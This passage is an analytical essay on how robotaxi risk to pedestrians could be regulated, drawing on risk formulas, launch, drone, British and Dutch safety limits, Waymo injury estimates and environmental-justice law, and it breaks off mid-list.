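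The comparison with medicine is imperfect because an unconscious patient may benefit directly from the new treatment and would probably die or suffer without any. A pedestrian who meets a test car doesn't need rescue, and the experiment exposes her to risk without benefiting her at that moment. This is a reason to ask more of road trials than of emergency medicine, for example by requiring companies to do as much testing as possible on tracks and in simulation first. That testing can't cover every situation. Goedicke and colleagues mention a Google car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which no plausible simulation would have included.

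The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed conditions for introducing technologies whose risks nobody fully knows. Among other things, those in charge should contain the hazards, expand gradually, watch the results and be able to stop. The people exposed should have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw from it. Robotaxi companies have generally expanded city by city, and California did stop Cruise. But Rosa can withdraw only by staying off the streets where the cars drive, which is hardly an option because she walks everywhere.

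European law doesn't fill this gap. Article 61 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of certain high-risk systems under Article 60. Those articles apply to uses such as hiring and education, and the Act leaves motor vehicle safety largely to separate vehicle-approval laws. Extending Article 61 to robotaxis would also be impractical, since a company can't get consent from everyone its cars encounter.

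Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies give the public data in return for testing cars on public roads. Each company would share detailed information about how its cars operate, with more detail on crashes, near-crashes and cases where the automation disengages, through a body that the public trusts. The stronger argument for sharing is from beneficence. If one company's car handles a junction badly, another's is likely to as well, so secrecy makes every other trial more dangerous than it needs to be. Makers of medical devices already have to report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to a public database that their competitors can read.

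Shared data are less convincing as compensation. They may make the streets safer in a few years, but they do nothing for somebody whom a test car injures tomorrow. Goedicke and colleagues call data sharing an imperfect substitute for consent. Street recordings also show people who haven't agreed to have their images shared. Sharing positions and speeds without faces would avoid most of this problem. An injured pedestrian would still need money, so both kinds of compensation are needed.

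### Writing the distribution of risk into software

A driverless car distributes risk every time it adjusts its position in its lane. Goodall describes a patent for a car that, when between a large truck and a small car, moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer. Goodall objects that this moves risk between them "without anyone's consent".

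Another patent, from Google, gives a numerical example of such a choice. A car is stuck behind a truck, and its software has to decide whether to move over for a better view of the traffic light. The software multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
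| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Losing the camera's current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |

*Part of an example in a Google patent, from Goodall.*

A 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian therefore counts the same as a 1 in 10 chance of losing a camera view. These figures are only examples, and Google may never have used them. But any planner of this kind needs an exchange rate between risks, and Goodall sees it as an advantage that investigators can read and change the rate. A planner that learned to drive from recordings may have no such rate to inspect.

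Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to write fairness into the calculation. Several times a second, a planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. Theirs first works out the risk that each path poses to each road user,

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H the harm it would do, from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed,

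Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a two-tonne car at 25 mph hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is walking across its path, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 24 mph and the car's by less than 1 mph. The planner therefore assigns nearly all the harm to the pedestrian. It ignores age and sex, which keeps it from valuing some lives above others but also means that it treats a frail person as no easier to injure than a healthy one.

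It then combines the risks into a single cost:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B | The average risk to all road users |
| J_E | The average difference in risk between two road users |
| J_M | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| J_R | Each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility for it (from 0 to just under 1), added up |

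*The terms of the cost function. The paper prints the last one as J_B in the formula, but its text shows that J_R is meant.*

The weights w set how much each term counts. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a pedestrian a risk of 9 in 10,000, and another gives each of them a risk of 6 in 10,000. A planner that minimizes only the average risk takes the first path, where the average is 5 in 10,000 rather than 6. If the planner gives equal weight to the average and to the difference between the two people's risks, it takes the second path, which is safer for the pedestrian, because the difference is 8 in 10,000 on the first path and zero on the second.

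Equality can also make things worse for one person without helping anyone. Suppose a third path gives both people a risk of 9. Compared with the first path, the average rises from 5 to 9 but the difference falls from 8 to 0, so their sum, which the planner minimises, falls from 13 to 9. The planner would put the passenger in more danger for no benefit to the pedestrian. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and a designer could meet it by rejecting any path that is worse for someone than an alternative without being better for anyone else.

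A more serious problem for pedestrians is that the responsibility term can cause the formula to reward the planner for putting them in more danger. The term gives less weight to people who break traffic rules, such as someone crossing where it is illegal, as Elaine Herzberg did. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner will never try to increase such a person's risk without some benefit, but the formula divides the total risk by the number of road users and doesn't do the same for responsibility. With three road users and a responsibility of 0.5, the pedestrian's risk has a combined weight of 1/3 − 1/2 in these two terms, which is negative. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would correct this.

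In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner, using equal weights, with a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with their planner, while the risks to the car itself were similar. The results for simulated crashes were less clear, with both planners doing about the same total harm to vulnerable road users. The other road users in the simulation didn't react to the car, and the team left the responsibility term out of the test.

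The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, which it may not exceed unless every available path does. For example, it will wait behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. Nozick's problem with adding up small risks applies here too, because the limit covers one manoeuvre at a time. If the limit were one in a million and ten robotaxis passed Rosa each day, each posing a risk just below it, her yearly risk would be about 36 in 10,000, six times her risk in the uneven city.

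Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit and the weights open. They want all road users to agree on them, but they also want to let users choose and plan to study users' preferences. Those aims conflict if "users" means the people who ride, because many people would rather buy a car that protects its passengers. Rosa, who isn't a passenger, would have no say in the setting.

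## Numerical limits on risk to third parties

Geisslinger and colleagues left others to choose the maximum risk that their planner may impose. Regulators of rockets, drones and chemical plants have already set such limits to protect people who take no part in the activity.

Car makers have less numerical guidance. Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that ISO 26262, a central standard on faults in car electronics, gives no figure for how much risk is unreasonable. Engineers could treat a driver assistance system as safe enough if the driver could override it. An automated driving system has no such driver, and a 2022 EU regulation requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria.

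### Limits for each launch or flight

An American company may launch a rocket only if the risk to the public stays within several limits. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits the collective risk to 0.0001 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries) per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. It also limits the chance that any given member of the public becomes a casualty to one in a million.

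Each limit rules out some launches that the other would allow. Suppose a rocket flies over a city and gives each of a million people a one in a billion chance of serious harm. Each person's risk is a thousandth of the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 0.001, ten times the collective limit. Suppose another rocket passes a farm where ten people live and gives each of them a 1 in 200,000 chance of serious harm. The expected number of casualties is only half the collective limit, but each person's risk is five times the individual limit.

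A company must add together the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to get the collective figure, so it can't use the full allowance for each hazard. But in 2016 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, gave launch and reentry separate allowances, so a vehicle that goes up and comes back can use the full allowance twice. The limits don't cover paying passengers, who sign a statement that they understand the risks, much as robotaxi riders accept the terms of service.

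The launch rules also limit the expected harm if a failure does occur. One way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, however unlikely that failure is. A similar rule for robotaxis could limit the chance that a car that has just hit somebody injures them further with its next move. Cruise's car in San Francisco would not have met that limit.

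Drone operators in Europe work with a limit based on flying time. For many of the riskier flights they use SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The 2024 version aims for no more than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have nothing to do with the flight. The reasoning behind it is

deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × people per km² × area hit in km² × chance of death for someone in that area

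If a falling drone killed everyone within an area of 10 square metres, each crash over a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre would kill 0.05 people on average. To stay within a limit of one death per million flight hours, the drone could crash there no more than once in 50,000 flight hours. Over farmland with five people per square kilometre, it could crash once every 50 flight hours and still meet the limit.

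Operators normally look up a ground risk class, based on the drone's size and speed and the population density below, instead of doing this sum themselves. They can lower the class by fitting a parachute, for example, or by showing that fewer people will be exposed. A higher class generally brings stricter requirements for the drone's design and the crew's training. A city could classify streets for robotaxis in the same way and demand more evidence before allowing the cars into the most crowded ones.

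SORA's target counts only deaths, although a small delivery drone is more likely to cut or bruise somebody than to kill them. A robotaxi limit that counted only deaths would leave out most of the pedestrians the cars injure.

### Britain's ceiling and the duty beneath it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work in Great Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for any member of the public who has to bear a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. HSE calls a yearly risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. It describes both figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and it still relies on the framework.

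Between the two levels, a company must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and prevents harm worth £600,000. A company that simply compared costs and benefits would reject it. But if costs have to be more than twice the benefits to count as grossly disproportionate, the company must take the precaution, because it costs only about 1.7 times the benefit.

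Neither HSE nor the courts have set a fixed formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear inspectors have started from a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A company can't use the calculation to avoid following established good practice. By June 2025, HSE had begun reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on these decisions, but it does not intend to change the principles (HSE, 2025).

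HSE combines a ceiling on risk with a cost test because a cost test alone doesn't limit what one person may have to bear for everyone else's benefit, which is the complaint of Hansson's repairman in the leaking factory. If there were only a ceiling, a company would have no reason to make cheap fixes once it was under the limit.

The ceiling for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the public's. The American launch rules also allow ten times as much individual risk for workers at neighbouring launch sites as for the general public. Both ratios are far below the factor of 1,000 that Starr proposed between voluntary and involuntary risks. They only loosely measure how much consent matters, since workers at a neighbouring site didn't choose the launch next door.

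### Dutch limits and accidents that kill many people

The Netherlands limits risk by place. A municipal policy published in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2026), the government's publication service, defines location-specific risk as the yearly chance that an accident with a hazardous substance kills a person who stays at that spot continuously and unprotected. For homes, schools and hospitals near a hazardous site, the national limit is one in a million a year. The assumption of constant exposure is unrealistic, but it lets officials map the limit without knowing who lives there or how often they go out.

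Dutch policy also treats one accident that kills ten people as worse than ten accidents that each kill one. A decree in Staatsblad (2004), the Dutch official gazette, defined group risk as the yearly chance of accidents that kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people. The guide values for hazardous sites were 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, so an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times rarer. Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that practice in several European countries had converged on the same pattern,

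yearly chance of an accident with N deaths < 1 / (1,000 × N²)

HSE is far more permissive. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, while the European formula sets the limit at 1 in 2.5 million. HSE's figure comes from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE is stricter about new housing beside a chemical plant, because refusing permission costs much less than rebuilding an existing site. The same reasoning supports setting limits for robotaxis before a fleet arrives.

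The Dutch guide values never became a hard legal limit, and national law no longer requires the calculated curve, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a guide from the Dutch public safety institute, NIPV. An evaluation had found that the curve didn't suit how officials and residents thought about danger (NIPV, *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*). The new approach maps areas where people indoors may lack enough protection from fire, explosion or toxic gas. Municipal plans must still take account of the chance that ten or more people die, under a rule quoted in Uijt de Haag (2026). At least one province still uses the old guide value for some new developments (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18*, 2024).

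A single robotaxi is unlikely to kill ten pedestrians at once, but a faulty software update could cause crashes across a city on the same day. Rules written for explosions don't specify whether those crashes would count as one accident, so a regulator who adopted a group limit would have to decide that in advance.

| Activity | Who is protected | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US space launch | The public as a whole | Expected deaths and serious injuries per launch | 0.0001 |
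| | One member of the public | Chance of death or serious injury per launch | 1 in 1 million |
| | One worker at a neighbouring site | Chance of death or serious injury per launch | 1 in 100,000 |
| Work activities in Britain | One member of the public, ceiling | Chance of death per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| | One member of the public, broadly acceptable | Chance of death per year | 1 in 1 million |
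| | People near a major industrial site | Chance per year of an accident with 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 |
| Dutch hazardous sites | A person at a home, school or hospital | Chance of death per year if always there | 1 in 1 million |
| | A group near the site | Chance per year of an accident with 10 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 (guide value) |
| Drones under SORA | Uninvolved people on the ground as a whole | Expected deaths per flight hour | 1 in 1 million |

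*Limits and targets for risk to third parties.*

### A pedestrian's yearly risk from robotaxis

To compare a robotaxi fleet with the yearly limits, a regulator has to convert injuries per mile into a risk per person:

individual risk = injuries per mile × miles driven in the area per year / people exposed

Waymo's cars drove about 15.3 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area in the second quarter of 2026, or about 61 million a year at that pace. At the fleet's overall rate of seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, they would have about 1.6 such crashes a year. Because seven is a small count, the true average could be from 0.6 to 3.2. At the overall benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 21 over the same distance.

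The real human figure for the Bay Area may be higher, because the overall benchmark averages all of Waymo's cities. A regulator could instead use the separate figures for each city, which Waymo offers as a download. The San Francisco benchmark for all injury crashes is 78% above the average for all of Waymo's areas, while the rate for Waymo's own cars in the city matches their average elsewhere.

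The answer also depends on how many people share the risk. The 2020 census counted 873,965 residents in San Francisco and about 3.57 million in the three counties that stretch from there to San Jose.

| People exposed | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1 in 553,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 170,000 |

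*Average yearly chance of injury as a pedestrian, assuming one person injured per crash.*

Both rows are approximate. The first assigns all of the Bay Area mileage to the city, so it overstates the average resident's risk, and it leaves out commuters and tourists. The second includes many people who rarely see a robotaxi. A company could make the average risk look four times lower, without making any street safer, by choosing the larger area.

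HSE's limits are for deaths. If one pedestrian injury in 50 is fatal, as in the earlier example about passing cars, the average San Franciscan's yearly risk of being killed by a Waymo is about 1 in 28 million, far below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. Human drivers would also fall below that level, at 1 in 2.1 million. The average risk would reach HSE's ceiling only if the fleet were about 200 times as dangerous as human drivers and killed 87 pedestrians a year. A ceiling that applies only to the average resident would therefore do almost nothing to protect pedestrians from a fleet of this size.

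### The people an average leaves out

HSE faced the same problem with gas. Between 1994 and 1999, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE stepped up enforcement against these landlords despite the low average risk.

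Robotaxi risk also varies from person to person, depending on how much they walk, how many robotaxis use their streets and how badly a collision would injure them. The next table starts from the average San Franciscan and changes one of these factors at a time.

| Pedestrian | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average resident | 1 in 28 million | 1 in 2.1 million |
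| Walks five times as much | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 420,000 |
| Also walks on streets with ten times the average robotaxi traffic | 1 in 550,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Is also frail, so that one injury in ten is fatal | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 8,300 |

*Yearly chance of death. The multipliers are invented, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.*

The frail walker's risk is 250 times the average. It would be above HSE's ceiling with human drivers, but with Waymo's cars it falls between HSE's two levels, where a company must show that further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The table's figures also depend on Waymo's cars being equally good at avoiding everyone, which nobody has shown for children or wheelchair users.

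How much a regulator can demand therefore depends on whose risk is assessed. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of hazardous sites to consider hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people outside the site. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, also withdrawn, generally asked for no precautions beyond good practice once a risk was broadly acceptable, though companies still had to consider obvious and cheap ones. For higher risks, inspectors could demand more spending where many children or elderly people lived nearby, because these groups are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable. A robotaxi company could stop at good practice if it presented only the average San Franciscan's risk, but if it had to consider the frail walker's, it would also have to justify every precaution it had left out.

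Suppose that driving more slowly on the busiest streets would halve the 1.6 injuries a year. At $500,000 per injury, the figure in Rosa's example, the benefit is about $395,000 a year. With a factor of 2, the company would have to slow down unless doing so cost more than about $790,000 a year, or 1.3 cents for each mile it drives in the Bay Area. With a factor of 10, the threshold would be about 6.5 cents a mile. The cost would come mostly from longer journeys, and the company could estimate it from its trip records.

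This test would protect pedestrians more than the ceiling does, because it can require an improvement even when a fleet is already much safer than human drivers. The test is weaker because the company supplies most of the figures. HSE wants companies to show how the result changes when they vary their assumptions, and a regulator could require the same for robotaxis.

### Replacing a more dangerous driver

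A rocket launch adds danger to places that would otherwise be free of it. A robotaxi may take the place of a driver who is more dangerous. The net effect on pedestrians is

change in injuries = (robotaxi rate × robotaxi miles) − (human rate × human miles replaced)

If Waymo's 61 million Bay Area miles replace half as many human-driven miles, its cars injure 1.6 pedestrians a year and prevent about 10.5 injuries, so about nine fewer people are hurt. A limit based only on the 1.6 injuries leaves out the prevented injuries, which are the main argument for having the cars.

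The contrast with other industries is only partial, though. A new chemical plant that replaces a leaking one still has to meet the limits. HSE explains that people accept the risk from electricity, which kills several people a year, because it saves many more by powering lifts, lights and life-support machines. But those benefits don't normally entitle an electricity company to exceed the risk limit for someone who lives beside a dangerous substation.

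HSE also looks at whether a precaution moves the danger somewhere else. In its example, an extractor fan protects factory workers by blowing fumes into the neighbourhood. The robotaxis in Rosa's uneven city similarly move danger between streets, so the subtraction in the formula has to use the robotaxi miles added on her street and the human-driven miles removed from it.

A rigid ceiling can also block an improvement. Suppose human drivers give someone on a very dangerous street a 1 in 5,000 chance of death a year, and robotaxis that are 13 times as safe replace half of that traffic. The person's total risk falls to about 1 in 9,300, of which the robotaxis contribute only about 1 in 130,000. The total is still above the 1 in 10,000 ceiling, so a regulator who applied the ceiling to it would reject the service and leave the person at nearly twice the risk.

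Comparing an automated fleet only with human drivers has the opposite fault, because it treats the present risk from traffic as acceptable. South Korea's 85 road deaths per million people a year amount to a risk of about 1 in 12,000, just under HSE's ceiling for the public. China's 188 per million amount to about 1 in 5,300, well above the ceiling. These figures include drivers and passengers, so the risk to pedestrians is lower. Still, few regulators would license a new industry that killed people at such a rate, and a fleet that only matched human drivers would continue it.

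A regulator therefore needs both a comparison and a cap. The comparison should cover all the traffic on a street and show that pedestrians there are at least as safe as before. The cap should limit how much robotaxis contribute to the risk faced by the most exposed people. In the example of the dangerous street, the service passes both tests. A fleet that circled there without replacing any human driving would fail the comparison, even if its contribution was under the cap.

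HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is too high for such a cap. HSE chose it with the hardest-to-control activities in mind, and says that most British industries do much better. Waymo's cars would already narrowly meet a cap of 1 in 100,000 for the frail walker in the table. That cap is therefore a reasonable place to start, although a regulator would need real data on exposure before setting the number.

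### When fleets grow

Limits per operation, like Geisslinger and colleagues' limit per manoeuvre, don't limit a person's total risk from repeated operations. Somebody exposed to the maximum risk of 1 in a million from each of 100 launches a year faces a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. SORA's target doesn't limit total risk either. If drones that just meet the target fly for 1,000 hours a year over the same 1,000 people, each person's average risk of death is 1 in a million a year. At 100,000 hours a year, it is 1 in 10,000, although every flight still meets the target.

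Whether robotaxis meet the collective limit for a launch could depend on what counts as one operation. A five-mile Waymo trip carries about 0.00000013 expected pedestrian injuries, nearly 800 times below the limit. A day's driving by the whole Bay Area fleet carries about 0.0043, or 43 times the limit. Many of those injuries would be too minor to count as casualties under the launch rules, but even if only one in ten were serious, the day's total would be about four times the limit. For its limit on major accidents, HSE assesses all of one company's chemical units at a site together, or a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods. The nearest equivalent for robotaxis is a company's entire fleet in a city.

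Even that is not enough if several companies operate in the same city. Five fleets that each give Rosa a 1 in 100,000 chance of death together give her a 1 in 20,000 chance. A city would have to limit the total risk from all robotaxis and divide that limit among the operators, perhaps in proportion to how much human driving each one replaces.

A fixed collective limit is a poor way to control growth. If Waymo drove ten times as far in the Bay Area at the same injury rate, its cars would injure about 16 pedestrians a year instead of 1.6. A limit of five injuries a year, for example, would stop the expansion even if every extra mile replaced one driven by a more dangerous driver. An individual limit restricts growth only where it concentrates cars around the same people.

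A regulator could apply an individual limit without arguing about populations by following the Dutch and imagining a reference person. For robotaxis, this could be a pedestrian whom a set number of the cars pass each day, since someone who stood in the road all year would not be a sensible reference. This example again assumes that a car passes 20 pedestrians a mile and that one injury in 50 is fatal.

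| Robotaxis that pass the reference pedestrian each day | Yearly chance of death |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 106,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,600 |

*At Waymo's overall rate of pedestrian injury crashes.*

About 800 human-driven cars a day would be enough to reach HSE's ceiling. If the cap were 1 in 100,000, a fleet with Waymo's present record would reach it at about 1,060 passes a day. To grow further on that street, the company would have to make its cars safer or slower there, or reroute some of them. As the fleet grew, the same cap would allow less risk per pass.

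The reference pedestrian's risk would depend heavily on the assumed 20 pedestrians a mile, which companies could replace with counts from their sensor logs. The American launch rules offer a useful precedent for checking such estimates. eCFR requires the operator to compare the data from each flight with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the same vehicle flies again. Robotaxis can't stop for this comparison after every trip, but a regulator could require it before a company installs new software or adds cars.

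The human benchmark also becomes less useful as fleets grow. While most drivers are human, researchers can measure how often they injure pedestrians on the same streets. If robotaxis make up most of the traffic, the remaining human drivers may not be typical, and the older figures will come from cars and roads that no longer exist. A fleet could then stay 13 times as safe as the drivers of the 2020s for decades without improving. HSE expects companies to review tolerable risks periodically in case new knowledge or technology makes a further reduction practicable. In a city with few human drivers left, that duty and the individual cap would have to replace the comparison with human drivers.

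## Environmental justice and the distribution of risk

A cap on individual risk protects the most exposed people regardless of who they are. Environmental justice is the principle that no group should bear an unfair share of hazards and that those exposed should have a say. Its supporters also ask whether the most exposed people repeatedly come from the same groups.

The idea of environmental justice grew out of American disputes over where to put hazardous waste. In 1982 North Carolina began burying soil contaminated with PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, in Warren County, which was poor, rural and mostly Black. Residents lay down in front of the trucks and police arrested more than 500 people, but the landfill went ahead. A year later, federal auditors found that three of the four hazardous waste landfills they examined in the Southeast were in mostly Black communities. In 1987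 a national study by the United Church of Christ concluded that race predicted the location of commercial waste sites better than income did.

Researchers then disagreed about which areas to compare. The church had compared postal areas. In 1994 a team at the University of Massachusetts compared census tracts, which are usually smaller, and found no consistent national link with race. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha later pointed out that a waste site near the edge of a tract also affects people in the next one. When they counted everyone within a fixed distance of a site, they found a larger racial gap than earlier studies had. Anyone who audits robotaxis has to make a similar choice, because the boundary of a service area is a poor guide to which streets the cars use most.

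Theorists such as David Schlosberg distinguish three demands within environmental justice. The first is a fair distribution of harms and benefits. The second is fair procedure, which gives the people exposed enough information and a real chance to influence the decision. The third is recognition, which means noticing groups that standard methods overlook, as the main driving datasets overlook wheelchair users. A common American definition, quoted in National Law Review, refers to "fair treatment and meaningful involvement", which covers distribution and procedure but doesn't mention recognition.

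### The federal order and its revocation

President Clinton made environmental justice a federal duty in February 1994 with Executive Order 12898. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Actions To Address Environmental Justice in Minority Populations and Low-Income Populations* (1994), directed each agency to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse human health or environmental effects" of its work on minority and low-income populations. Agencies often did so by adding an analysis of affected communities to their environmental reviews. The order set no limit on the harm a community could bear, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

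President Clinton's environmental justice order survived four later presidencies, including Donald Trump's first term, according to E&E News' *Trump scraps Clinton EJ order, calling it ‘discrimination’*. Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders* (2025) says that he had revoked two of President Biden's orders on the subject the day before, and told agencies to close their environmental justice offices as far as the law allowed. These actions changed no statute. The Clean Air Act, for example, still requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider groups at special risk when it reviews national air quality standards. Civil rights law still forbids organisations that receive federal money to discriminate by race, although since a 2001 Supreme Court decision private citizens can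 sue under it only over intentional discrimination.

The loss of the order matters fairly little for robotaxis. It applied to federal agencies such as NHTSA, but state agencies decide whether a robotaxi company may carry passengers in California. Even federal agencies responded to the order with analyses more often than with refusals.

### New Jersey's duty to refuse

New Jersey went much further in 2020. Its law applies in "overburdened communities". According to River Network's *Environmental Justice Law (SB 232)*, a census block group qualifies if at least 35% of its households have low incomes, at least 40% of its residents belong to a minority or a state-recognised tribal community, or at least 40% of its households have limited English. The state's Department of Environmental Protection lists eight types of facility that the law covers, including major sources of air pollution, landfills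 and scrap-metal yards.

A company that wants to build a covered facility in an overburdened community must assess the existing pollution and health burdens and those the facility would add. It must publish this impact statement online and hold a public hearing, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's environmental law blog. The agency must then refuse a new facility that would "cause or contribute to" combined burdens higher than those in other communities, in the wording quoted on LexBlog.

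The words "contribute to" make the test strict. Suppose a neighbourhood scores badly on 17 of the burdens the state measures, while the typical comparison community scores badly on 13. A new scrapyard that worsens any of the 17 can fail the test even if its share is small. A test of each facility alone would allow ten small polluters in, one after another.

Under the statute's one exception, the agency may allow a new facility that serves a compelling public interest "in the community where it is to be located" (New Jersey, 2023). Benefits to the rest of the state don't count. *Detaching Agency Deference*, an article in a Vermont law review, objects that the statute doesn't define "compelling public interest" and that courts tend to defer to the agency's reading. The agency's rules, in force since April 2023, narrow the phrase to essential environmental, health or safety needs of the community's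 residents, and exclude economic benefits. But a later administration could rewrite those rules more easily than it could change the statute.

According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor, the agency can impose conditions on existing facilities that want to expand or renew a permit, but can't refuse them on these grounds alone. A neighbourhood that was overburdened in 2020 therefore keeps most of its old polluters. In 2024, after a review under an interim order based on the law, the agency also set conditions when it let a sewage authority build a new gas-fired backup power plant in Newark's heavily industrial Ironbound district.

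### The turbines beside Memphis

People near xAI's Memphis data centre have borne a burden from AI that they may never use. The centre, Colossus 2, trains the chatbot Grok and gets its power from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers needed no air permit if each stayed for less than a year. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over 27 turbines under the Clean Air Act. Its lawyers calculate that the plant could emit a maximum of more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, but this is not a measurement of actual emissions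 (Earthjustice, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*). By July regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, and the company agreed to remove them all by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The court has not yet ordered any penalty or pollution controls. In November Mississippi's permit board upheld a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). A Memphis campaigner quoted by the NAACP complained that her city "was never given a seat at the table", although it breathes the same air.

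### Who is already in danger on the road

Long before robotaxis, some groups of Americans were much more likely than others to be killed while walking. Matthew Raifman and Ernani Choma (2022) found that Black Americans died at more than twice the rate of white Americans per mile walked, and at more than four times the rate per mile cycled. Since these rates are per mile, the gap can't come simply from Black people walking or cycling further. The magazine *Governing* found that the pedestrian death rate from 2008 to 2012 was about twice as high in poorer neighbourhoods of metropolitan areas as in richer ones. That rate was per resident, so part of the gap may come from poorer people walking more.

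Roads explain some of the difference, because wide, fast roads with few crossings often run through poor neighbourhoods. Drivers' behaviour may explain some of it too. In Portland, Oregon, Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins (2015) had three Black men and three white men, dressed alike, step up to the same crosswalk and wait for a driver to stop. Twice as many cars passed the Black men, who waited 32% longer. The experiment was small and took place at only one crossing. An automated car that yields to every pedestrian it detects would remove this kind of discrimination, provided that it detects everyone equally well. The evidence on whether public detectors work equally well across skin tones is mixed. A company could repeat the Portland comparison with its own recordings.

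If robotaxis injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, they would prevent the most injuries in the places where human drivers now injure the most pedestrians. Whether that happens depends on where the cars operate and whose driving they replace.

There is little evidence on where robotaxis cause trouble. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and very poor district downtown. They regard this as a warning about testing in a vulnerable community. The count is hard to interpret, though, because the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so firefighters there had more chances to encounter a robotaxi blocking their way. If the area produces 15% of the city's calls, one would expect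 about 11 incidents. The sample is also small, and the underlying share could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%. Blocking a fire engine may still do more harm in a district that needs one so often.

*Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (2025) used machine learning to relate crash severity to the surroundings. Crashes were more severe in residential neighbourhoods and less severe in mixed commercial areas. The study didn't control for traffic volume or crash frequency, so a busy shopping street with many minor crashes could look safe. Its severity measure also doesn't directly represent human injury. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to break down by neighbourhood, so data on miles, speeds and close calls on each street would be more informative.

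### Who gets the rides

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, wrote environmental justice into its driverless programme in 2020. Cruise (2021), applying for a permit, listed the four goals:

- protecting passenger safety
- extending the benefits of the technology to all Californians, including people with disabilities
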